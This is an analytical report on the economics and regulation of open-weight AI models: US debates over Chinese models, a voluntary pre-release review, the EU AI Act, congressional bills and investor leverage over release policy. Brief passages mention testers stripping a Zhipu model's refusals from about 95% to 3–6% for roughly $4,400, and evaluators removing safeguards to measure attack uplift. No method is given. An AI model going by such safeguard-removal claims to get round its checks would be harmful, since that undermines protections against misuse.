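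More computing does not necessarily mean more training either. Wing VC cites a projection that running finished models will take up two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. If the remaining third is all training and developers cut it by half, total computing would fall by a sixth, and a 25% increase in the use of finished models would make up for it. Chip makers and cloud companies could then earn as much as before while progress on new models slowed.

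They could also pay for more training, but so far their support for independent open-weight developers has been modest. Nvidia's $800 million stake in Reflection is a thousandth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

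## How government decisions change the prospects of each approach

Investors have to guess what governments will do as well as what customers will buy. A rule can change an investment decision by adding compliance costs, changing the size of the market, or changing the chance that a government bans the product.

Suppose a developer needs $700 million to train a model and expects a gross profit of $1 billion from it, for a net gain of $300 million. Tests and paperwork that cost $20 million would hardly affect the decision. A rule that shut the model out of a tenth of its market would reduce the gain by $100 million. A 25% chance of a complete ban would reduce the expected gain by $250 million, even if the ban never came. Fixed costs affect small developers more, because the same $20 million would double the cost of a model that took $20 million to train.

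A rule against one group of models can also make another group more valuable. Reflection's investors, for example, would gain if American companies could no longer use Chinese open-weight models.

### The White House debate over Chinese models

American officials had considered such restrictions before the debate of July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four ideas from 2025:

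- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- Two security offices considered a public warning about Chinese developers.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.

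Officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared, and the idea came up again. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times account summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

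These measures would probably have hurt some Chinese developers more than others. A cloud company can host a model under the MIT licence without dealing with its developer. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, so a ban on such dealings could have stopped large American companies from legally hosting K3. The Entity List is weaker than it sounds because it mainly restricts exports to the listed company. Zhipu is already on it, but Hugging Face could still download Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and use it to investigate a break-in.

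The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on national security grounds, although Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. The administration backed away from restrictions and turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any developer over the distillation allegations.

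Closed developers have meanwhile acted on their own. Zhou reports that Anthropic made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, closed tens of thousands of accounts and started charging for some malicious requests. Anthropic says that after these steps, outsiders could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text. David Sacks suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to intervene.

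The threat of a ban on Chinese models can deter buyers even without a new law. Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by using a Chinese model but would have to spend $500,000 to replace it quickly after a ban. The model is worth adopting only if the company expects to use it for at least six months before a ban. A source told Axios that purchasing rules, blacklist threats and public pressure were already having a "slower and more durable" effect than a ban would.

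In November the administration was discussing whether to put further pressure on companies by making them state on their websites that they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Posting a notice costs almost nothing, so the rule would work only if companies feared how customers or politicians would react. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

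### Voluntary review for closed models

In early June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for testing the strongest models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that developers can submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it and that the order rules out compulsory licensing. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August.

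The government review in the White House's AI guidelines covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities, and exempts American companies' open-weight models, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The review will probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX may fall outside it. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later.

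Government review before release makes closed models more expensive relative to open ones, mainly by delaying them. If review takes one month of a three-month lead over open-weight models, the developer has two months to recover its training costs instead of three, so the monthly premium it needs rises by half. The loss is smaller if the developer can do its own final checks during the review, or if its open-weight rivals also have to wait because they distil the released model.

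Review may also make closed models a safer investment. In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release, and officials are probably less likely to do that to a model they have already tested. A month's delay would also cost a leading developer much less revenue than publishing its weights would. The exemption matters more to a company that is undecided about publishing, such as one whose model is only slightly better than those people can download.

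Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exemption. Downloaders can remove a model's safeguards, so a voluntary review of those safeguards would achieve little, and the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The first reason is weak, because testers can examine a model with its safeguards removed. The second fits what Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said about the administration being "extremely interested" in building American open source. But *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that a White House list of 15 critical technologies, published in August, left out open-weight AI.

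Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the exemption might also help Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed developers dominating the market than of Chinese competition. A voluntary American review would not have applied to Moonshot or Alibaba even without the exemption.

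Officials told companies in August that the Trump administration was considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review if their abilities improved sharply. The US government had not announced an extension by early December, but it has kept the framework secret, so a change could go unnoticed.

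Secrecy itself puts developers who haven't seen the review criteria at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company like Nvidia, which attended, can plan for the criteria, while a startup that publishes weights cannot tell how capable its next model can be before the exemption is in doubt.

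### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act also treats open models more leniently, but its exemption ends where the most serious risks begin. The Act sets these duties for developers of general-purpose models:

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary model that qualifies as open source | Model with "systemic risk", open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
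| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations, incident reports and protection against theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. These requirements are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the data.

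A developer loses the EU AI Act's open-source exemption if it charges for the model, though it can still sell optional services around a model that is otherwise free. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement above a certain scale. The revenue thresholds in the licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would therefore probably disqualify both, while an ordinary MIT licence would qualify. The exemption gives developers a reason to choose a permissive licence, but it mostly reduces paperwork, such as technical documentation. A developer that expects $15 million a year from outside hosts is unlikely to give that up for the exemption.

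The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the total is

6 × weights used for each token × training tokens.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion weights but uses 23 billion at a time, so a model of this design would reach the threshold after about 72 trillion training tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion if it used all its weights for every token. An efficient design can therefore keep a capable open-weight model below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be designated.

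For investors, this makes openness most beneficial for small and medium-sized models, because a company training a very large one has to pay for safety evaluations whether or not it releases the weights.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best. They also acknowledged that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.

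Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb, one of the companies examined, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. These include an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. The maker of the programming tool Cursor built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

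The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them and their origin is easily lost. But DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one inside a larger system might take up to six months. The Huawei comparison therefore fits the risk of hidden dependence better than it fits the difficulty of replacing the models.

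*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. Some would restrict Chinese models by barring them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and by creating a standard for recording where a model came from. Others would support American developers of open-weight models by giving them access to federal computers and telling federal agencies to buy their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

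Federal computing time would lower the cost of training, and agency purchases would give a developer like Reflection revenue it could show to investors. The bar on using Chinese models in contract work could reach well beyond the government. A software company with both federal and private customers may not want to maintain two versions of its product, and would then drop Chinese models for everyone. The recommendations are not binding, and the chairmen published them just after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping.

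### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed bills on both the safety of models and their origin. Three major safety proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of the three was law on 4 December. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, began in July as a bill for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A separate bill followed the break-in at Hugging Face (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Another would promote American open models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026), and Zhou describes two proposals on government purchasing.

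| Proposal | Main provisions | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Officials would have to act before release |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Adds delay and a chance of refusal |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Developers could have to pay for harm by copies they cannot correct |
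| "Kill switch" bill | Power to shut down or restrict risky models | Little effect on copies people have already downloaded |
| China FIREWALL Act | No federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern", or of software built on them | Smaller market for Chinese weights |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | No Defense Department use of models from ten or more Chinese developers, or of models derived from them | Smaller market for Chinese weights and American versions of them |
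| Open-source promotion bill | Support for American open models and publicity about the risks of Chinese ones | Larger market for American weights |

The safety bills would be harder on open developers than on closed ones unless the final texts treat open weights separately. If officials refuse to approve a closed model, its developer can add screening on its servers and apply again. An open developer would have to change the model itself or sell it only through an API. Liability has a similar effect, because a closed developer can correct a fault in the only copy of its model, while an open developer remains exposed to liability for every copy in use.

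The defence bill counts a model as derived from a restricted one if its developer fine-tuned, compressed, merged or distilled the restricted model. An American startup that saved money by fine-tuning Qwen could therefore lose the Defense Department as a customer, and its investors would have to check where its weights and training data came from. Developers who trained from scratch would become more attractive.

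### China's support for open release

The Chinese government has given its developers several reasons to publish weights. According to the House report, China's State Council, or cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State funds and state-owned shareholders help leading developers bear heavy losses, and some developers get subsidised computing. This support lowers their cost of capital, because a state investor may accept influence or technical independence in place of some of the financial return. The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so they have reason to stress the role of the state. Moonshot's shortage of chips and its large private funding rounds show that Chinese developers also publish for commercial reasons.

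China may benefit at home as well. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models speed up the use of AI in Chinese factories, logistics and robots, which produce specialised data that developers can use to improve their next models. If that is right, China could gain from open release even if the developers earned little.

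There are some signs that China is tightening access to its models. The House report notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate terms. DeepSeek's December policy and Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 add safety checks, though the companies adopted these themselves. A general end to open release is less likely because the government wants influence abroad and the developers need outside servers.

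A restriction on foreign access to Chinese models could work only for future models, but it would change the value of companies outside China. American inference providers would lose their supply of new Chinese models, while Reflection and Amazon would face less competition. An investor in both an inference provider and an American developer would be partly protected.

### Whether rules should follow capability or form of release

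The August framework exempts models based on how their developers release them. Critics want rules to depend on what a model can do. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute abilities instead of by how far they trail American ones. A model that can write a complete cyberattack is dangerous even if a closed model can write a better one. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of an advanced Chinese model's release. The assessment could warn companies quickly but would come too late to stop the release.

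Amodei's proposal also uses capability to decide which models to test, and it covers all sufficiently capable ones. OpenAI told the New York Times that both open and closed models have a role and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain if their open competitors had to bear the same costs. Their argument is still reasonable, because under the August framework a developer could avoid review of a dangerous model by publishing its weights, which cannot be undone.

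Supporters of lighter rules for open models reply that the same rules burden some developers more than others. A closed developer with billions in revenue can easily pay for tests and lawyers, while a university or a startup that gives its model away cannot. According to Axios, Sacks wrote on X that the leading closed developers want the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A high capability threshold, however, would exempt most small developers from these costs, and the government could pay for the remaining developers' tests. The cost argument is therefore stronger against a broad rule than against one that covers only a few leading models.

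Other people think releasing a model's weights should count against it, because the same ability is more dangerous when nobody can monitor its use. The House report gives the example of a Zhipu model whose refusal rate testers reduced from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny. A rule based only on how models behave at release would treat this model as safer than it is.

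A government could reconcile these positions by using capability to decide which models need a test, and the form of release to decide what the test should cover. An open-weight model would have to pass without its safeguards, while a closed one could pass with them. Measuring capability cheaply and early enough is difficult. Training compute, the EU's measure, is easy to estimate in advance but is a poor guide to the capability of a well-designed smaller model.

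The House chairmen and the defence bill use a third criterion, a model's country of origin. This makes sense for risks that depend on the developer, such as hidden behaviour or a sudden end to new releases. It does not address misuse, since a criminal can use American weights just as well. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, argues for separate measures against each threat and warns against copying China's protectionism. It also notes that it is hard to audit what goes into any AI model, not only Chinese ones. A record of each model's origin and training would help with that problem wherever the model was made, and developers who already publish their data could provide one most easily.

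## How investors can influence a developer's release policy

An investor has to bargain with a developer over whether to publish a model's weights, whereas a government can forbid publication. The investor's influence depends largely on how easily the developer could get the same money, computing power or customers elsewhere.

### Whether an investor's money makes a difference

Additionality is the difference between what happens with an investor's money and what would have happened without it. Suppose a fund objects to a developer's plan to publish a powerful model and withholds $100 million from the developer's $2.5 billion funding round. Reflection's round in early 2026 was about that size, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money.

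If a fund refuses to invest but other investors have offered $4 billion, the developer gives the fund's place to one of them and still raises $2.5 billion. The refusal might lower the share price slightly. If the developer had to accept a valuation of $24.75 billion to attract the replacement, its existing owners would give up shares worth about $23 million more. The developer would still have the same budget and could publish the same model.

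If the offers total only $2.4 billion, including the fund's $100 million, the fund's refusal leaves the developer with $2.3 billion. The missing $100 million would cover about 20 days of computing at the $150 million a month that Reflection agreed to pay. The developer might train a smaller model or look for money again sooner, but it would have little reason to change its release policy. The refusal could matter far more if the other investors had agreed to pay only once offers reached $2.4 billion, because the whole round might then collapse.

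An investor rarely knows in advance how much other investors will offer in a funding round. If it sees a 10% chance that nobody would replace its $100 million, refusing to invest reduces the developer's expected budget by $10 million.

The same reasoning applies to investors who want more openness. Investing in a popular open-weight developer mostly displaces another investor's money, but a grant for a fully open model that no company would build can pay for work that would not otherwise happen.

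### Refusing to invest

Finance researchers have studied refusal mainly through divestment, which means selling the shares of companies one objects to. The sellers have to lower their price to attract buyers. A lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, so fewer of its projects look worth funding. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, asked whether this effect is large enough to change what companies do. They approximate the increase in the cost of capital as

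M × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| M | Extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets | 6% |
| V | Share of the stock market made up of companies that some investors avoid | 27% |
| γ | Share of investors' money whose owners avoid those companies | 2% |
| ρ | Correlation between the returns of the avoided companies and the others | 0.93 |

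With these values, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) calculated an increase of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A company with a $1 billion project would need to earn about $44,000 more a year to satisfy its investors. The effect is small because the two groups of shares rise and fall together, so the remaining investors need only a tiny discount to hold more of the avoided shares. Even if investors with a third of all invested money avoided these companies, the increase would be only about 11 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen think investors with more than 80% of the market would have to avoid them for the effect to be significant.

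They also looked at how share prices changed when companies joined or left a stock index for socially responsible investors. Prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

These results apply well to Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, whose shares anyone can buy. A small investor who sells Meta shares because the company publishes weights, or because it has stopped publishing its best ones, will not change Meta's budget.

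The formula fits private developers less well because it assumes that many investors trade freely, whereas a private developer sells new shares to a small group. If the investors who refuse hold half of the available money, γ/(1 − γ) is 1 instead of 0.02, which makes the effect about 49 times as large. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank pledged most of OpenAI's $122 billion round, and few other investors could have replaced any one of them. But an endowment that refused OpenAI $100 million would have reduced the round by less than 0.1%. Refusing to invest is therefore effective only if the investor is very large or few others want to fund the developer.

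### Paying for a different choice

Berk and van Binsbergen expect a larger effect from investors who fund worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) explain how such an investor could change a company's behaviour even when ordinary investors have plenty of money to offer. Their example is pollution, but the theory also fits a developer deciding whether to test an AI model thoroughly before publishing its weights.

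Suppose the developer's owner has $100 million, and thorough testing adds 10% to the cost of a project without adding revenue. The owner can promise investors only about 62% of the expected revenue, because an owner who kept less would have too little reason to work hard. Applying Oehmke and Opp's formulas to these illustrative values gives three possible outcomes:

| | No thorough testing | Testing, ordinary investors only | Testing, with a responsible fund |
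|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $500 million | $367 million | $550 million |
| Paid by the owner | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Paid by ordinary investors | $400 million | $267 million | $300 million |
| Paid by the fund | None | None | $150 million |
| Expected revenue | $650 million | $433 million | $650 million |
| Expected repayment to ordinary investors | $400 million | $267 million | $300 million |
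| Expected repayment to the fund | None | None | $100 million |
| Owner's expected profit | $150 million | $67 million | $150 million |

With only ordinary investors, an owner who cares about profit skips the tests, because testing makes the project smaller and less profitable. The fund changes this by accepting an expected loss of $50 million, which leaves the owner no worse off for testing. The loss is worthwhile if the fund values preventing the harm at more than $50 million.

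A fund that only wants to avoid owning careless developers would buy shares in developers that test their models anyway. It would lose nothing and have no effect. Oehmke and Opp conclude that a fund has to give up some financial return to have an impact, and that its rules must say so. This makes it hard to raise money, since each saver would prefer someone else to bear the loss. They see this as a reason for states to own such funds, though they note that many people enjoy contributing.

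The assumption that ordinary investment is plentiful fits OpenAI and Anthropic, so a fund would have to compensate them for nearly all they lost by changing their release policies, which could be billions of dollars. A smaller developer with few backers would be cheaper to influence.

A strategic investor can also accept a loss on its investment if it gains elsewhere. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, including the computing and research behind them. That is more than 30 times its stake in Reflection. A charitable fund that only wants more open-weight models adds little to such a sum. It may achieve more by paying for something Nvidia has less reason to buy, such as independent safety tests.

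### Supplying computing power

A company that owns scarce chips can influence a developer more quickly than one that supplies only money, because the developer can't train or run its models without chips. SpaceXAI, for example, can end its computing contract with Reflection at 90 days' notice. The supplier has this influence only if the developer can't easily rent chips elsewhere and the supplier is willing to lose a customer.

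More computing power can also make a developer less open, whatever its supplier wants. Moonshot, for example, would have less reason to publish weights if it had enough chips to serve all its customers. A public agency that offers time on a supercomputer can avoid this by requiring publication in return.

The best-known case is Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues (2023), in *The Openness of AI*, a history published by the research arm of a venture firm, give the main dates:

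- In 2015 OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish.
- In 2017 its leaders decided that a non-profit could not pay for the computing they needed.
- In April 2018 its charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.
- In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model.
- In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return.
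- In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, half of it as credits for its cloud.
- In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2.
- In March 2023 it announced GPT-4 without revealing even the model's size.

OpenAI predicted in its charter, 15 months before Microsoft invested, that it would publish less, and it released the full GPT-2 four months after the investment. This timing is evidence against the view that Microsoft made OpenAI close its models. But OpenAI already knew when it wrote the charter that it would need large investors, which may have influenced what it promised.

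OpenAI gave both competition and safety as its reasons for keeping GPT-4's details secret. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, said the company had been wrong to share so much, because publishing an extremely powerful AI would be a bad idea. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, instead blamed "pressure to monetize".

Microsoft's investment probably made OpenAI more likely to close its models, without Microsoft having to ask. The cloud credits were worth $500 million, enough for about eight years of computing at OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 rate of spending. They let OpenAI train much larger models, which were expensive to run and from which it had to earn money. Another large investor would probably have had a similar effect. Without one, OpenAI might have stayed more open but built weaker models. Its concerns about safety and competition could also have led it to close its models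 under any owner.

Microsoft's stake did not rule out open weights later. It was still a major shareholder when OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025.

### Amazon, Anthropic and the July letter

Anthropic did not sign the open letter supporting open weights, although two of its large shareholders, Amazon and Google, did, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, announced that Amazon had signed on 27 July 2026, the day Amodei published his statement. Amazon might seem well placed to influence Anthropic's position on open weights, because it has invested tens of billions of dollars in the company and also sells it computing power.

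Anthropic still did not sign. This shows that a developer can openly disagree with two of its largest investors, but it is a weak test of their power because neither is known to have asked Anthropic to change its mind. Anthropic was also in a strong position to refuse because it had raised $65 billion in the previous quarter and was preparing to list on the stock market.

Amazon had little reason to insist. Its cloud service, Bedrock, sells both Claude and open-weight models, so Amazon earns money whichever a customer chooses. Threatening Anthropic's computing supply would have put Amazon's Claude sales and the value of its Anthropic shares at risk. Amazon could also get an open-weight model without Anthropic's help, and in December it released its own, Ergo.

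Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed for a shorter time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Microsoft signed on the first day and OpenAI did not. 吕 thinks Microsoft wanted to avoid depending on a single closed supplier. OpenAI signed within days, perhaps because Microsoft persuaded it, but Google's signature and public criticism could also explain the change. Signing changed little for OpenAI, since it kept its best models closed.

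### Board seats

An investor that buys a large stake in a private company can often negotiate a seat on its board. The board appoints the chief executive and can require management to bring major decisions to it, such as whether to publish a model's weights. A director also sees plans and test results that outsiders do not, and can object before a release.

A single director chosen by an investor can easily lose a vote on a board of seven or nine, and must act in the interests of the company, not just the investor. Competition law may keep a strategic investor off the board of a developer whose products compete with its own. A contractual right to veto certain decisions is therefore stronger than a board seat, but founders with many funding offers are unlikely to grant one.

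An investor without a board seat can still affect the board's decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no seat, offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. Altman was back in charge within days. Microsoft's ability to hire the staff and give them computing power mattered more than a single board vote would have.

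### Shareholder votes

*Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) compares selling shares with voting them. In the paper's model, if 10% of investors sell their shares in polluting companies, fewer than 10% of those companies become clean, because the lower prices attract investors who don't care about pollution. Voting works better when investors own small stakes in many companies.

Suppose a company could spend $500 million on longer testing before it publishes a model's weights, and this would prevent $2 billion of expected harm to others, for a net benefit to society of $1.5 billion. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $500 if shareholders approved the testing. If she values each dollar of net benefit to society at even a thousandth of a cent, the testing is worth $15,000 to her and she votes for it. A founder who owns 10% would lose $50 million, so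 he votes against it unless he values each dollar of that benefit at more than 3.3 cents.

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), the published version of the paper, concludes that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, selling works better, though neither method generally produces the best outcome.

The theory has three limits when applied to publishing weights. First, small shareholders cannot outvote a founder who controls most of the votes, and Broccardo and colleagues give Mark Zuckerberg as an example. Second, private developers have a few large backers instead of many small shareholders, and those backers would bear much of the cost of a safer policy. Third, the theory assumes investors agree about what harms society. Nearly everyone prefers less pollution, but well-meaning shareholders could vote either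 way on open weights.

The main reviews of AI shareholder proposals show none so far that asked a company to publish or withhold a model's weights. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) listed eight AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart, on subjects such as board oversight, training data, misinformation, chatbots, water use and jobs. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) also mentions no proposal about releasing weights at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta.

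A shareholder proposal at Meta came closest to addressing release policy. It called the company's main models "somewhat open source" but asked only for a report on the risks of using outside data (PRI, *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Meta*). Shareholders rejected it on 27 May (Webull, *Meta Shareholders Reject Proposal On Dual Class Capital Structure*, 2026). Meta had filed its list of proposals eight days after launching the closed model Muse Spark, so shareholders had almost no time to respond to the change of policy. Their first real opportunity will be the 2027 meeting.

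Meta's other shareholders cannot pass a proposal without Mark Zuckerberg's support. Glass Lewis reports that founders hold 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, although they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value. A proposal backed by every other Meta shareholder would get only 39.2% of the vote. In 2024, a proposal for a report on the risks of generative AI failed at Meta despite winning 56.3% of the independent vote, according to *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) by Open MIC, one of the groups that filed the proposal.

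Support for AI proposals has also fallen. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta it averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Shareholders were especially reluctant to tell boards how to organise their work. A proposal to put Alphabet's audit committee in charge of AI oversight won 3.7%, while one for Amazon to report on how data centres affect its climate targets won 18.4%. A request for a report on how a company decides whether to publish weights would therefore probably win more support than an instruction to publish or withhold them.

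Investors would have a better chance at Amazon and Microsoft, because no founder controls most of their votes. But shareholders may find it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, used to tell companies whether they could exclude a proposal. It stopped doing so for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude reached a vote. Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that the SEC is now moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals.

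Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027. Its meeting on 8 December includes a proposal on whether customers use its technology to abuse human rights. Investors with more than $300 million of Microsoft shares filed it, up from $80 million the year before, when it won over 26% of the vote (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*, 2026). A vote of that size does not bind the company, but it can lead managers to meet the investors and explain their policy.

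### Pressure from limited partners and savers

A venture fund's limited partners, such as the pension funds and endowments that supply its money, usually cannot tell its managers which companies to back. They have the most influence before they commit, when they can ask for a written promise that the fund will not invest in certain developers, or will require safety tests from those it backs. After they commit, they can mainly threaten to stay out of the managers' next fund.

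A limited partner, such as a pension fund, often has only a small share of any one investment. Suppose a pension fund provides $200 million of a $5 billion venture fund, which puts $250 million into a developer. The pension fund's share of that investment is $10 million. A popular venture manager could also replace a pension fund that asked for too much, so several large limited partners would have to make the same demand to influence the manager.

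Savers have even less direct influence, because fund managers usually cast the votes for them. FF News reported that 45% of the customers surveyed by the pension company PensionBee supported a proposal for an AI oversight committee at Amazon, but it won only 10% of the shareholder vote. Fund managers' votes may explain part of this gap, but PensionBee's customers may also differ from other savers.

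Even the largest funds have limited power over a company that its founders control. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a proposal for more oversight of Alphabet's government contracts. Investors who supported the proposal did not expect it to pass, but hoped the pressure would lead Alphabet to review its practices.

### Purchasing

Customers can make safety tests or published weights a condition of buying a developer's products. This works only if they spend enough for the developer to care and could use another model instead.

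Customers have little influence over a developer whose weights they can use without paying. Airbnb and DoorDash ran Chinese models without paying the developers, so switching to another model would not have reduced those developers' sales. Cloud companies have more influence, because they decide which models to host and may share revenue with the developer. But a cloud company that refuses to host a popular model loses customers to its competitors.

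Buyers who want open weights could instead promise future business to a developer that publishes them. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million of profit over three years by releasing a model. If it makes a gross margin of 45% on hosting and support, 75 hospitals would each have to promise to spend $1 million a year on those services for three years to cover the loss. The promise makes a difference only if the developer would otherwise have kept the model closed.

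### A condition on publishing weights

An investor can also write testing into the funding contract. Oehmke and Opp describe two ways to do this. The company can sell a bond whose terms specify what it must do, or sell the investor shares that carry control over the decision. They note that control works better when a contract cannot describe the required behaviour precisely. Because "adequate testing" is hard to define, an investor would probably want both written terms and some control. In plain words, the condition might be:

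1. Before publishing the weights of any new or altered model, the company will give it to an outside examiner that the company and the investor have both approved. Models well below the ability of those already public are exempt.
2. The examiner will remove the model's refusals, train it further, and measure how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
3. The examiner will send the full results to the board and the investor at least 60 days before the planned release.
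4. The company will not publish the weights if the results exceed the danger limits attached to this contract.
5. If the results are within the limits, the company will publish the weights within 90 days.
6. A director chosen by the investor must confirm in writing that the company has met these terms before it publishes anything.

The fifth term is for investors who want openness as well as safety. Without it, a developer could meet the condition by never publishing a model, and the investor might unintentionally fund a closed one.

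A developer could refuse an investor's condition on its release policy. If a funding round has more willing investors than room, a fund with $100 million that insists on the condition would probably have to pay more for its shares or give up its place. A developer is more likely to accept the condition if it needs the money or if the investor supplies something rare, such as computing power.

A developer might also break the promise. Suppose the investor pays $400 million in four equal parts and can stop if the company breaks the terms. After three payments, the company has only $100 million left to lose. If publishing early is worth $150 million, the threat is too weak, and after the fourth payment the investor has nothing left to withhold. A court could award compensation but could not recover the weights. The investor's director therefore needs the power to stop a release beforehand, though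 that would not prevent theft or a leak by an employee.

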